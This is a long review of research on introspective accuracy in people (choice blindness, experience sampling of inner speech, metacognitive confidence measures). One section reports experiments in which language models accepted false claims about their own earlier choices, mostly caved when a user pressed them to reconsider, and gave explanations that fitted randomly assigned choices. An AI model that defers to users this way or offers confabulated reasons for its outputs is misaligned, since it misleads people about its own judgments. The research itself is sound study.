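The idea that people notice switches but don't report them is less convincing when the choices are between faces. In a second experiment by Grassi and colleagues, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women. They reported 60% of the switches at the time, but later picked out only 29% of the rest. Either they had missed more of them or they found unfamiliar faces harder to remember. The original card trick may also be more convincing than a computer version, because people readily suspect computer errors. Many of Johansson and colleagues' participants were surprised when they learned of the trick, which suggests that at least some had been fooled. The 13% in that experiment probably underestimates how often people noticed, but nobody knows by how much.

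### Switching the choices of annotators and models

Companies that train language models often show people two AI responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the answers in training. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used this task to test people and models on similar material. Fifty people recruited online compared 20 pairs of responses each. Four times, the page asking them to justify their choice showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. They objected to 18 of the 200 switches (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none.

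If every annotator had a 9% chance of objecting to each switch, we would expect about 34 of the 50 to object to none of their four switches. In fact 39 objected to none, so the result is little evidence that some annotators were better at detecting switches than others. Someone who misses all four switches could still have a true detection rate of around 50%.

Many annotators seem to have remembered more than they reported. In 69 of the 200 cases, the justification described the response they had originally chosen, even though a different one was on the screen. It described the switched response in only 42 cases. One of these annotators had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer became associated with the planet Venus. When shown a response that called Lucifer himself a planet, the annotator praised it as specific and accurate. Another 71 justifications, such as "Good response. I like it",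 were too vague to match to either response. Language models first sorted the justifications, and Wu checked the sorting by hand.

Some of these results have less interesting possible explanations. People who described their original choice may have barely read the second page. Annotators also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many may have had no strong preference. Nine people who had raised no objections described the switch in a questionnaire afterwards, which suggests that some annotators, like Grassi and colleagues' participants, had noticed and kept quiet.

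Wu then gave 200 pairs of responses to fifteen language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model chose one response from each pair and explained why. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model that it had preferred the other response and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

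By comparison, people missed 91% of switches. But the models had a large advantage, because they could reread both responses, their choice and their reasons in the conversation. The human annotators could see only one response and had no record of which they had picked. A person with the same record as the models would presumably catch far more switches, so the two figures do not show that models know their own preferences better than people do.

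Wu also ran a version in which the models initially gave only the label of their choice, without reasons. Four models then accepted the false claim significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1 going from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six still rejected it almost every time, and one got better at rejecting it. Wu concludes that some models had been catching the false claim by matching it against their written reasons, not by monitoring themselves. This can't be the whole explanation, because the label was still there and contradicted the claim. Perhaps some models read it and deferred to the user anyway. Models certainly deferred in another condition, where Wu correctly stated their choice but said the other response was much better and they should reconsider. Among the thirteen models with usable data, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%.

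Hiding the whole record would not make the comparison fair either, because a person would still remember the choice. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), models reliably reported a secret choice if an earlier message had told them what it was, but without such a message they had no particular choice to retrieve. When the researchers let a model pick at random and added the result to the conversation, its later explanations fitted whichever option it had picked, so they are not evidence of why the model made that choice.

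The label on an earlier answer also affects whether a model keeps it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models tended to stick with an earlier answer when they could see it and believed it was their own. When the researchers attributed the answer to another model, seeing it made no significant difference. People rely on outside cues too. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected the face they had wanted if they reached it through the wrong action. So a person who catches a switch may have noticed something wrong with the procedure without recalling what they preferred.

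Altering the model's own words is closer to the card trick, because rereading them does not reveal the original. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) secretly replaces a word in a model's reply while the model is still writing it, and checks whether the model comments on the change. But the new word is unrelated to the old one, so a model could spot it just because it makes no sense there. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) inserts whole passages that could plausibly be the model's own, and later asks the model whether it wrote everything attributed to it. That is harder to answer from the text alone, although asking also alerts the model to possible tampering, much as the final interview did for Johansson and colleagues' participants.

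## What does descriptive experience sampling show about differences between people?

Descriptive experience sampling (DES) suggests that people's inner lives differ a great deal. Some people report talking to themselves for much of the day, while others report hardly ever doing so. Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, has been trying since the 1970s to get faithful descriptions of what people are thinking or feeling at a given moment. His method is to interrupt people at random during an ordinary day and then question them closely about what they were experiencing. Psychologists have no record to check these descriptions against, whereas in experiments where they secretly switch a photograph, they know which face the person chose.

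### From the beep to the interview

*Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* (Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey, 2013) describes how descriptive experience sampling works. A participant carries a beeper during her day. When it sounds, she tries to identify whatever she was experiencing in the last instant before the beep, and makes notes. She collects about six such moments in a day, and interviewers go through each one with her within 24 hours. She then usually repeats the cycle on three to eight more days.

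One participant, Ellen, was watching the police show *Cops* when the beeper went off. She was silently yelling "Turn those sirens OFF!!" in her own voice, and she was also absorbed in the red and blue flashes at the left of the screen. The interviewers, whose job was to doubt her, accepted the yelling because she was very confident about it and her account stayed consistent under questioning.

On their first day, most people can't describe their experience in the instant before the beep. They say instead that the beep startled them, that they had felt grumpy all day, or that they always talk to themselves. DES researchers therefore discard the first day's reports, as Hurlburt explains in *On Investigating Inner Experience*.

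The interviews also train participants. New participants often begin with "I was saying to myself that...", and the interviewer asks for the exact words. In a typical exchange, the participant changes "saying" to "thinking", then offers what she might have said, and finally says that she doesn't know. The interviewer tells her that this is no problem, but that if she is ever saying something to herself when the beep sounds, he would like to know what it was. He does not try to work out whether she had really been talking to herself this time. On later days, many such participants stop reporting inner speech. Hurlburt thinks that they had been using "saying to myself" for many kinds of wordless experience. For example, someone who reports saying to herself that a man is a jerk may simply have been angry.

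The word "thinking" is even less reliable. Hurlburt and Heavey (2015), in *Investigating Pristine Inner Experience*, give the example of three people who all say "I was thinking". Alice means she was talking to herself, Betty means she was seeing a picture in her mind, and Carol means she had a sensation in her heart or stomach. A questionnaire about thinking would make them look alike, and it could also make two people with the same experience look different.

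According to the *Descriptive Experience Sampling Codebook*, researchers have little interest in why an experience occurred and want participants only to describe it. This avoids questions such as why someone preferred a pair of stockings, which Nisbett and Wilson thought people answer from shared theories. But people also have theories about what goes on in their minds. In Nautilus' *I Didn't Know My Mind Was So Strange Until I Started Listening*, a writer trained in cognitive neuroscience says they had assumed that mental life was mostly a single inner monologue.

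Several features of DES are meant to keep such theories out of the reports. Because the beeps are random, participants can't choose moments that fit their picture of themselves, and researchers can't choose moments that fit a hypothesis. The interviewer asks what the participant was experiencing at the beep, without announcing an interest in inner speech or any other kind of experience. Training teaches participants to notice when they are describing what they are usually like instead of what they just experienced.

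### Thirty students, ten moments each

Heavey and Hurlburt (2008), in *The phenomena of inner experience*, used DES to examine ten moments from each of 30 students. Five kinds of experience were common:

- inner speech, such as Ellen's silent yelling;
- inner seeing, which means having a picture in mind;
- unsymbolized thinking, a definite thought that comes without words or images;
- feelings, meaning the experience of an emotion;
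- sensory awareness, which means attending to a sensation for its own sake, as Ellen did with the flashes.

On average, each kind of experience occurred in about a quarter of the sampled moments, and some moments included more than one kind. But students differed widely, with some never reporting a given kind and others reporting it most of the time.

With only ten moments per student, chance alone would produce a good part of this spread. Suppose that every student has inner speech exactly 25% of the time. The standard deviation of their observed percentages would be:

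√(0.25 × 0.75 / 10) = 0.137, or about 14 percentage points

Among 30 such students, we would expect one or two to report no inner speech and another two to report it in at least half of their sampled moments. These two groups would look very different, although their minds worked in the same way. But the chance that any of the 30 would report it in seven or more moments out of ten is only about 10%. Students near the top of the range are therefore better evidence of real differences than students at zero.

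If true rates do vary, the observed variance is the true variance plus the sampling error. For a mean rate m, a true standard deviation T and n moments per person:

observed variance = T² + [m(1 − m) − T²] / n

The table applies this to a mean rate of 25% and ten moments.

| True standard deviation between students | Observed standard deviation | Share of observed variance that is real |
|---|---|---|
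| 0 points | 14 points | 0% |
| 10 points | 17 points | 36% |
| 20 points | 23 points | 73% |

Forty moments per student would raise the middle figure from 36% to 69%. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes the ten moments are independent. A student who spent both sampling days revising for an exam might seem to think mostly in words, when sampling her in another week would have given a different result.

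Mihelic (2010), in *Exploring the phenomena of inner experience with descriptive experience sampling*, ran a similar survey and again found each of the five in about a quarter of moments. Mihelic also reported statistically significant differences between people, so chance is unlikely to explain all the variation in their reports. People may have different experiences, describe the same experiences differently, or both.

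### Questionnaires and beeps disagree

If DES is right, many people are badly wrong about what usually goes on in their own minds. Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report*, gave 260 students a questionnaire about the five kinds of experience. For each kind, students marked one line from "Never" to "Always" to show how frequently they had it, and another from "None" to "All" to show how much of their inner experience it made up. Their answers, converted to percentages, averaged 68% for inner speech, 66% for inner seeing, 38% for unsymbolized thinking, 74% for feelings and 62% for sensory awareness. Taken literally, these figures imply that a typical moment contains about three of the five kinds at once, compared with a little over one in the DES figures.

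*Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics* (Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues, 2021) compared questionnaires with DES in three studies. The frequencies from the questionnaires were two to four times as high as those from DES. The researchers called the two sets of estimates irreconcilable and advised caution about questionnaire results.

Critics replied that the two methods measure different things. On one of the questionnaires, people rate how often they talk to themselves in particular situations, such as when they should have done something differently. Someone who is rarely in those situations could truthfully answer "very often" and still spend little of the day talking to herself. A mark near "Always" also doesn't have to mean nearly 100% of the time. These are good objections to treating the marks as exact percentages. They are less convincing for the question about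 how much of one's inner experience consists of inner speech, because that is close to what DES measures. The 260 students' average answer to that question was 66%.

Exaggeration would not matter much for comparing people if everyone exaggerated to the same degree, because talkative people would still score higher than the rest. In the 2021 studies, however, questionnaire scores had almost no correlation with DES frequencies. This is weak evidence against the questionnaires because the samples were tiny. With 12 people, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.57 to 0.57.

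Noise in both measures would weaken the correlation further. Answers to the two questions about inner speech agree only modestly, so the scale's estimated reliability is 0.50. If the reliability of DES frequencies is 0.73, as in the last row of the table, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.30, which a study of 12 people could easily miss. So it remains unknown whether people who believe they have a lot of inner speech have more of it than others.

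### Do readers hear the words?

The largest disagreement is about reading. Hurlburt compares two studies from 2018 that asked what readers were experiencing just before a beep. About 59% of reports in Moore and Schwitzgebel's study included inner speech, while readers in the DES study by Brouwers and colleagues were silently speaking the text in only 3% of moments.

Moore and Schwitzgebel's largest experiment had 1,233 participants, who each read a poem or part of a story on a screen. After 30 to 90 seconds, a beep sounded and the text disappeared. Participants then answered yes, no, or maybe to whether they had experienced inner speech in the final split second before the beep. Brouwers and colleagues had 16 participants, who first completed four days of DES in ordinary life, with about an hour of interviewing each day. They then read whole stories by F. Scott Fitzgerald and Ernest Hemingway,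 interrupted by eight beeps, and described their experience at each beep in an interview.

Hurlburt thinks Moore and Schwitzgebel's participants hadn't settled into normal reading and didn't know how to report a single instant. They also had to read the question on the screen, and may have heard those words in their heads. In Popular Science's *Not everyone has an internal monologue*, he compares asking a question in words to opening a refrigerator, where the light is on whenever you look but isn't necessarily always on. If everyone makes the same mistake, a sample of more than a thousand doesn't correct it.

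Part of the gap may come from what the researchers counted. The 3% covers only silently speaking the text. Brouwers and colleagues also found readers dwelling on particular words, speaking inwardly in response to the story, or inwardly saying something unrelated. Moore and Schwitzgebel's participants could have answered yes for some of these. They had also seen an earlier question that gave hearing a voice read in your head as an example of an inner voice, and the 3% doesn't include hearing.

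The training itself could also have lowered the DES figure. Participants who report inner speech have to supply the exact words, while those who report a wordless thought do not. They may learn that they were never speaking, but they might instead learn that it is easier not to mention speech, or that a real inner voice must come with words they can quote. Hurlburt accepts that his colleagues may have influenced participants to report too little inner speech, and that no data can show that their precautions worked. He says that researchers unconnected with him should try to replicate the results. In a useful replication, interviewers who expect plenty of inner speech would train half of the participants. If those participants also ended up near 3%, the interviewers' influence would be a much less likely explanation for the low figure.

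### Different experiences or different descriptions?

Moore's co-author Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, has debated DES with Hurlburt for years, and in 2007 they published a book about their interviews with one participant. Schwitzgebel doubts that people are reliable even about their current experience, though Nisbett and Wilson were willing to grant that they are. A confident, consistent report may still be wrong, and careful questioning may make a mistaken story more coherent without making it more accurate.

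Schwitzgebel asks, for example, whether you feel your feet in your shoes all day or only when you think about them. People disagree, and it isn't clear how anyone could find out who is right, since checking draws attention to the feet. Researchers using DES have to decide such cases. While Ellen was yelling at the sirens, there was more pressure on her left calf than on her right, but Hurlburt and Heavey do not count this as part of her experience at that moment. They agree that the boundary is blurred, but say the distinction is easy in practice because Ellen's yelling was so much more prominent than the pressure on her calf or a memory from years before.

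That answer works well for yelling but less well for faint sensations, where two people with identical experiences might differ on what is strong enough to report. One reports the pressure of her chair, while the other thinks it too slight to mention. Over many beeps, the first will appear to have more sensory awareness, and the difference will be stable enough to look like a trait. The same could happen with inner speech if one person reports every half-formed word and another reports only whole sentences.

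For *Interobserver Reliability of Descriptive Experience Sampling* (2002), Hurlburt and Heavey had two interviewers separately question ten people about six moments each. Comparing the two sets of interviews can show whether the results depend on who asks the questions, but not whether the participant was right, because both interviewers hear the same person, with the same habits of description.

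Mihelic came closer to measuring accuracy by having participants and interviewers rate how well each participant could capture and report experience. The two sets of ratings agreed to some extent, but Mihelic concluded that they could not establish how faithful the reports were. There was nothing to check the ratings against, so DES produces a frequency for each person but no accuracy score.

Hurlburt and colleagues write that good technique makes a faithful description more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and they leave readers to judge whether the investigators are skilled enough to trust. That is reasonable for exploratory research, but it doesn't help anyone rank people by introspective accuracy. Descriptive experience sampling provides fairly good evidence that people's trained reports differ, and some evidence that their experiences do. It provides much less evidence about who is describing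 their experience accurately.

### Looking for a check in the brain

Brain imaging might provide the missing ground truth. Hurlburt and three colleagues combined it with DES in *Exploring the ecological validity of thinking on demand* (2016). They scanned five people silently repeating words on instruction, then trained them in DES over four days. Each person then had nine scanner sessions with no task and described what they were experiencing at four beeps per session, for a total of 36 moments per person.

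The researchers compared moments of spontaneous inner speech with the earlier repetition task. When participants spoke silently on instruction, activity increased in a left frontal region involved in producing speech and decreased in a region that processes sound. When inner speech occurred spontaneously, activity increased in the sound region and did not change significantly in the frontal one.

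If these results hold up in more than five people, the reports reflected something real, because moments described as inner speech would be unlikely to share a pattern of brain activity if the descriptions were arbitrary. But the results also make it harder to use brain scans to check reports of inner speech. To mark a report as wrong, researchers would need to know in advance what brain activity accompanies inner speech. They could ask people to produce inner speech on purpose, but here that gave a different pattern from spontaneous inner speech. If they instead identified the pattern from spontaneous reports, they would have to assume those reports were accurate.

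### People who report no inner voice

Behavioural tests offer another check, because people who really have less inner speech should do worse at tasks for which it is useful. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, tested this with 47 people who reported a lot of inner speech on a questionnaire and 46 who reported little, recruited from opposite ends of a pool of 1,037.

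In one task, participants saw five words in a row and typed them in order. In another, they looked at two pictures, such as a bone and a cone, and judged whether the names rhymed.

| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Words recalled in the right place, unrelated words (out of 5) | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Words recalled in the right place, similar-sounding words (out of 5) | 3.43 | 3.02 |
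| Correct on rhymes with similar spelling, like "sock" and "clock" | 92% | 84% |
| Correct on rhymes with different spelling, like "drawer" and "door" | 84% | 78% |

The differences disappeared among people who said they had talked aloud during these tasks. This fits the idea that the others did worse because they had no silent substitute for speech, since carelessness or weak memory would probably have hurt them whether or not they talked aloud. The groups performed alike on two other tasks. People with little inner speech were as good at switching between adding and subtracting, even when they had to remember which came next. The groups also did not differ in how the categories "cat" and "dog" affected their speed at telling silhouettes apart.

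Nedergaard and Lupyan did not register their predictions in advance, and they caution that their study had less power to detect interactions, including the effect of talking aloud. Four people in the low group were not native English speakers, compared with none in the high group, which might have affected the results for rhymes. The relationship was also modest. Across the three kinds of word list, a difference of one standard deviation in reported inner speech went with a difference of 0.17 standard deviations in recall. Even if it is real, a relationship that weak is of almost no use for judging whether a particular person has described herself correctly.

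Nedergaard and Lupyan call the absence of inner speech "anendophasia". Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts that their results are an original contribution but objects that neither these results nor earlier ones show that anyone has no inner speech at all. Sampling with beeps can't easily prove a complete absence either. If a participant reports no inner speech in ten sampled moments, she could have it in as many as 26% of her moments. If she reports none over eight usable days with six beeps each, she could still have it in up to 6%.

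Mount Royal University's *Do we all have a 'little voice' in our head?* also raises the possibility that some people have an inner voice but mistake it for sensations or images. It points out that patients who lose their inner voice after a stroke report serious problems with memory, planning and self-control, and one would expect the same problems in anyone who had never had one. The normal results on task switching are some evidence against this expectation, although people who have always lacked inner speech may have found other ways to manage. The patients' problems may also come from other damage caused by the stroke.

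Hurlburt replied to both sides in *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* (2026). He argues that anendophasia concerns what a person does or doesn't experience, so it calls for a faithful description of that experience, which is different from validating a psychological measure. A questionnaire can predict who will struggle with rhymes and still be wrong about how often those people use inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan's results are therefore compatible with Hurlburt's view that questionnaires greatly exaggerate inner speech.

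One test of visual imagery depends less on skill or effort. Pupils narrow in bright light, and most people's pupils also narrow slightly when they imagine something bright. Kay, Keogh and colleagues (2022) found no sign of this second response in a group of people with aphantasia, who report that they cannot picture things in their minds. Their pupils reacted normally to bright shapes on a screen, and widened when they were asked to imagine four shapes instead of one. Pupils widen with mental effort, so these people were apparently trying. This combination would have been very hard to fake, and few of them can have known what response to expect. The results are good evidence that, as a group, they were right to say they lack something most people have.

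## How well do people know when they are right, and are the differences between them stable?

Confidence is easier to check than inner speech, because researchers can compare how confident a person was with whether her answer was right. In a typical experiment, a participant makes the same kind of decision hundreds of times, such as whether a small grid of letters contains more X's or more O's. She rates her confidence after each answer. Researchers usually make the task hard enough that people get about a quarter of the answers wrong. They use the ratings to study metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking.

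### Calibration and sensitivity

People's confidence can be accurate in two ways. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches the rate of correct answers. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the invented data below, Clara and David each answer 100 questions and get 70 right, but they rate their confidence very differently.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
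|---|---|---|---|
| Clara: "70%" | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| David: "95%" | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| David: "80%" | 40 | 16 | 40% |

Clara is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings don't help find her 30 mistakes. David is overconfident, with an average rating of 89%, but 24 of his 30 mistakes are among the 40 answers he was less sure of. If he lowered all his ratings, his calibration would improve and his sensitivity would stay the same.

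One standard measure of sensitivity is the area under the type 2 ROC curve. If every right answer is paired with every wrong one, it is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence rating, with ties counting as half. Clara scores 0.50, which is chance, and David scores 0.79.

The score also depends on how hard the task is. On a hard task more answers are guesses, and nobody can tell which guesses are right. In the simplest mathematical model, someone who uses the evidence perfectly when rating her confidence scores 0.80 if she gets 84% of the answers right, but only 0.66 if she gets 69% right. So a skilled person who has a higher raw score than an unskilled one may not be any better at judging her own answers.

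### The M-ratio

The M-ratio is the most widely used attempt to remove the effect of task performance. It divides meta-d′, which measures how well a person's confidence ratings distinguish their correct answers from their errors, by d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well they do the task.

Suppose a woman judges whether each of several hundred striped patches tilts left or right. She answers "right" for 84% of the patches that tilt right, which is her hit rate, and for 16% of those that tilt left, which is her false-alarm rate. Her d′ is:

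d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.0

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Someone who only guessed would have a d′ of 0.

Meta-d′ comes from her confidence ratings. For any given d′, the model predicts how often an ideal rater would be confident when right and when wrong. A computer program finds the d′ whose predictions best match the woman's actual ratings, and that value is her meta-d′. Suppose it is 1.6. Her ratings then separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as those of an ideal rater who gets 79% of the answers right, although she herself gets 84% right. Her M-ratio is:

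M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′ = 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.8

An M-ratio of 1 means a person's confidence ratings are as informative as the model predicts for an ideal rater with the same d′. A ratio below 1 means the ratings are less informative, as if the person had lost some of the evidence between answering and rating. At 0, their confidence is unrelated to whether they are right. A ratio above 1 is possible if they learn something after answering, for example that they have just pressed the wrong key.

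*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) warns that a ratio below or above 1 does not necessarily mean that someone has lost or gained information. For example, mixing easy and hard trials in an experiment can raise the ratio, because people can look insightful just by giving higher confidence ratings on the easy ones.

### How much do people differ?

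*Relating Introspective Accuracy to Individual Differences in Brain Structure* (Fleming et al., 2010) reported the experiment that drew most attention to differences between people. Its 32 participants saw two brief displays of striped patches, said which display contained a patch with higher contrast, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6 after each answer. A computer kept task performance almost constant by adjusting the contrast so that everyone would be right about 71% of the time.

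Everyone got between 70% and 74% of the answers right, but their metacognitive sensitivity ranged from 0.55, barely above chance, to 0.75. The differences were fairly consistent within the experiment. When Fleming and colleagues split each person's trials into two halves, the scores from the halves correlated at 0.69. A full test is more reliable than half of one, so the standard correction for length puts the full test's reliability at about 0.82.

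Some of this spread may come from the procedure. In the simplest model, an ideal rater who gets 71% of the answers right scores about 0.68, so the best participants scored above the ideal. Chance could explain part of that. Another likely reason is that the computer kept changing the contrast, which gave people a mixture of easier and harder trials that can differ from person to person. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, points out that if someone's concentration fluctuates, the computer makes larger adjustments, which can inflate their score relative to other people's.

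Guggenmos analysed a much larger sample of 6,912 people from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments with confidence ratings. Among those with at least 400 trials and reasonable task performance, the median M-ratio was about 0.8, but 2.4% had negative M-ratios and 4% had ratios above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, those figures rose to 4% and 10%. Because extreme scores were more common in shorter tests, they are probably mostly noise, and the people with the best and worst scores in a small study may not be unusual.

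People's scores also depend on the test. *Neural correlates of metacognition in education* (Fleur, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 160 students who did two tasks. In one, they memorised lists of words and then picked which of two words had been on the list. In the other, they judged which of two boxes contained more dots. Their M-ratios averaged 1.10 for memory and 0.65 for dots, and on each task some students scored more than four times as high as others. An M-ratio of 0.9 would be below average on the first task and well above average on the second. Anyone who compares a language model's M-ratio with people's therefore needs human scores from the same task.

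### Is there a difference in the brain?

Fleming and colleagues also scanned their participants' brains. People with higher metacognitive sensitivity tended to have more grey matter in the right anterior prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. The volume of this region was not related to how well they did the visual task or how confident they were overall. A link to anatomy would suggest that the differences between people last longer than one session, though practice can also change the brain.

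Later studies found related but not identical results. Allen, Glen and colleagues (2017), in *Metacognitive ability correlates with hippocampal and prefrontal microstructure*, tested 48 people on a task with moving dots. They measured properties of brain tissue instead of its volume, and looked first at places that earlier studies had reported. People with higher sensitivity had signs of more myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, in the right prefrontal cortex. The researchers presented this as an extension of Fleming and colleagues' 2010 result, but the link was strongest almost three centimetres from the spot reported in that study.

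Valk, Bernhardt and colleagues (2016), in *Substrates of Metacognition on Perception and Metacognition on Higher-order Cognition*, measured cortical thickness in 155 adults. Those with higher sensitivity on a visual task had a thicker cortex in the middle of the right prefrontal region. The relationship was weaker towards the side and not statistically significant. All three studies found a link with the right prefrontal cortex, but that is a large area, and the link differed in its location there and in the tissue property involved.

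Links between brain structure and psychological test scores generally have a poor record of replication. *Empirical examination of the replicability of associations* (2019) tested a wide range of scores in healthy adults and found that links with grey matter were uncommon. Exploratory searches overestimated these links, which rarely replicated in new samples. For any given score, more grey matter was as likely to go with worse performance as with better. The paper still calls it premature to declare a replication crisis, because earlier failures to replicate came from small samples and narrow methods. The 2010 result came from a search across the whole brain in only 32 people, so the link it reported is probably weaker than it first appeared.

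Results from patients are mixed too. *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder* (2023), a review of clinical research, describes one study in which people with substance use disorders had worse metacognition if they had less grey matter in the anterior prefrontal cortex. A study of people with psychosis found no such relationship.

The evidence that the region has some role in metacognition is better. Fleming's review *Metacognition and Confidence* (2023) describes patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex who had become worse at judging their own visual decisions, but not at judging their memory. Temporarily disrupting parts of the prefrontal cortex in healthy people can also change their confidence without changing their performance. But even if a region is necessary for an ability, its size may not explain why one healthy person has more of that ability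 than another.

### Do the same people score well twice?

A difference between two people helps predict their future behaviour only if it lasts. Guggenmos split each person's trials in the Confidence Database into two interleaved halves and correlated the M-ratios from the two halves across people. The correlation was at most about 0.6 with fewer than 400 trials per half, about 0.7 with 400 to 600, and about 0.85 with 600 to 800. With fewer than 400 trials, a person's M-ratio in one half was on average no closer to their M-ratio in the other half than to the group average.

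The correlation also depended on the design of the task. In simulations with 400 to 600 trials, it was about 0.8 when 80% of answers were right and about 0.4 when 60% were. In real studies with at least 400 trials, it averaged 0.83 when participants gave their answer and their confidence in a single response, and 0.51 when they rated their confidence afterwards.

Guggenmos calls these correlations test-retest reliability, but Rahnev points out that they measure split-half reliability, because both halves come from the same data. They can't show whether a person would score the same on another day. To find that out, Rahnev used an online experiment in which 70 people judged grids of X's and O's on six days, 500 trials a day. The table shows the test-retest reliability of two of the 17 measures he examined. The confidence gap is a person's average confidence when right minus their average confidence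 when wrong.

| Trials per day | M-ratio | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

With 400 trials, only about 42% of the variance in M-ratios reflected stable differences between people, a reliability of about 0.42. None of the other measures that correct for task performance reached a reliability of 0.50. With the same number of trials, d′ had a reliability of 0.84. Average confidence had a reliability above 0.86 at every number of trials tested.

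The confidence gap looks much more reliable than the M-ratio, but this may be because the gap depends on task performance. People who find the task easy have larger gaps, and the same people tend to find it easy every day. Rahnev suspects that if everyone performed equally well, the gap would be about as unreliable as the measures that correct for performance. The M-ratio is also less reliable because it divides one noisy number by another.

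These results come from a single dataset, although Rahnev notes that a study of 25 people by another team also found low reliability. In his review, Fleming describes the reliability of corrected measures as moderate. The studies he cites include his own from 2010, but its reliability estimate of 0.69 came from splitting a single experiment in half.

Low reliability over several days could mean that people's metacognition changes from day to day, or that the test is too short to measure it well. Rahnev's results are mixed. With samples of 100 trials, scores from odd and even trials in the same period correlated at 0.86 on average, which suggests that the test was precise and that people's metacognition did change. But using 400 trials instead of 100 nearly doubled the agreement between days, from 0.23 to 0.42, and it should have barely helped if 100 trials were enough for a precise score.

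The correlation between odd and even trials rose more than expected with sample size, from 0.42 with samples of 50 trials to 0.86 with samples of 100. The standard formula predicts that doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.42 should raise its reliability to only about 0.60. Ordinary noise is therefore probably a larger part of the problem than the 0.86 suggests, and longer tests should help. Rahnev recommends at least 400 trials per person for research on individual differences.

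Another of Rahnev's analyses shows how much a few ratings can affect the results. He deliberately worsened some of the confidence ratings from the same experiment, moving them one point down on a four-point scale when the answer was right and one point up when it was wrong. Changing 6% of the trials this way reduced the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.72. Someone who occasionally loses track of the scale could therefore score much worse than someone equally insightful who never does.

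If M-ratios average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3, a reliability of 0.42 means that someone who scores 1.1 today should expect to score only about 0.93 on another day. A second person who scores 0.8 today has about a 37% chance of outscoring the first next time, so one session would be a poor way to tell which of them is more self-aware.

People's average confidence is much more stable. In *Large-scale experimental investigation of the reliability of confidence measures*, Bouleau, Lebreton and Jacquemet (2025) repeatedly drew samples of trials from 103 studies with about 6,000 participants. Their estimates of average confidence stopped becoming more reliable after roughly 50 trials, and were more stable than their estimates of how often people were right. They describe their results as an upper bound on the reliability of such measures. But average confidence doesn't measure how well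 people know when they are right. Clara and David could both keep the same average for years even if Clara were much better at spotting her own mistakes.

Even so, the differences in metacognition are unlikely to be pure noise, because they correlate with other traits. Fleming cites research in which people with worse metacognition on laboratory tasks tended to be more dogmatic about politics.

### One ability or several?

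If metacognition is a single ability, people who are good at judging whether they saw something correctly should also be good at judging whether they remembered something correctly. The evidence for a single ability is strongest when the tasks are similar. In *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks*, Song, Kanai and colleagues (2011) gave people two visual tasks that involved unrelated properties of an image. People's metacognitive ability on one task correlated strongly with their metacognitive ability on the other, although their task performance did not.

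Valk and colleagues compared tasks that had much less in common. Besides doing the visual task, their 155 participants watched short videos of people talking about their lives, answered questions about the facts and about what the speakers were thinking, and rated their confidence. Metacognitive sensitivity on the two tasks correlated at −0.08, and Valk and colleagues concluded that the two abilities appear to be independent.

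That conclusion is too strong, because noise weakens correlations, as in the example about questionnaires in the homes study. The visual task had 120 trials and the video task only 48, so both scores were probably very noisy. If their reliabilities were 0.30 and 0.20, the same formula would shrink a true correlation of 0.30 to:

0.30 × √(0.30 × 0.20) = 0.07

With 155 people, an observed correlation of −0.08 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.08. The study is good evidence against a strong relationship, but it could easily have missed a modest one. Research that uses M-ratios can also miss real relationships. If each M-ratio had a reliability of 0.42, the M-ratios for two identical abilities would correlate at only 0.42.

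*Towards a common conceptual space for metacognition in perception and memory* (Mazancieux, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) reports that larger studies with better measures have often found positive correlations between metacognition in memory and in perception. The size of these correlations varies a lot, and they seem to appear when people choose between two options but not when they say whether something was there.

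Some of the correlations may also be too high. Many of the studies used a statistical method that estimates everyone's scores together, which can inflate the relationship between tasks. People who are confident in one task also tend to be confident in others, and overall confidence affects the M-ratio somewhat in practice, though in theory it should not. Two M-ratios could therefore be correlated just because people use confidence scales consistently. A good mood or better concentration could also help with both tasks. Mazancieux and colleagues found no evidence that a single mechanism handles all metacognition, and judged most of the evidence for a general ability to be weak.

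A more direct approach is to ask people to compare their confidence across tasks. In one experiment that Mazancieux and colleagues describe, participants said whether they were more confident in a decision about something they saw or something they heard. They made this comparison as precisely as they compared two decisions that used the same sense. This suggests that people can put confidence from vision and hearing on a common scale, but nobody had shown the same for perception and memory.

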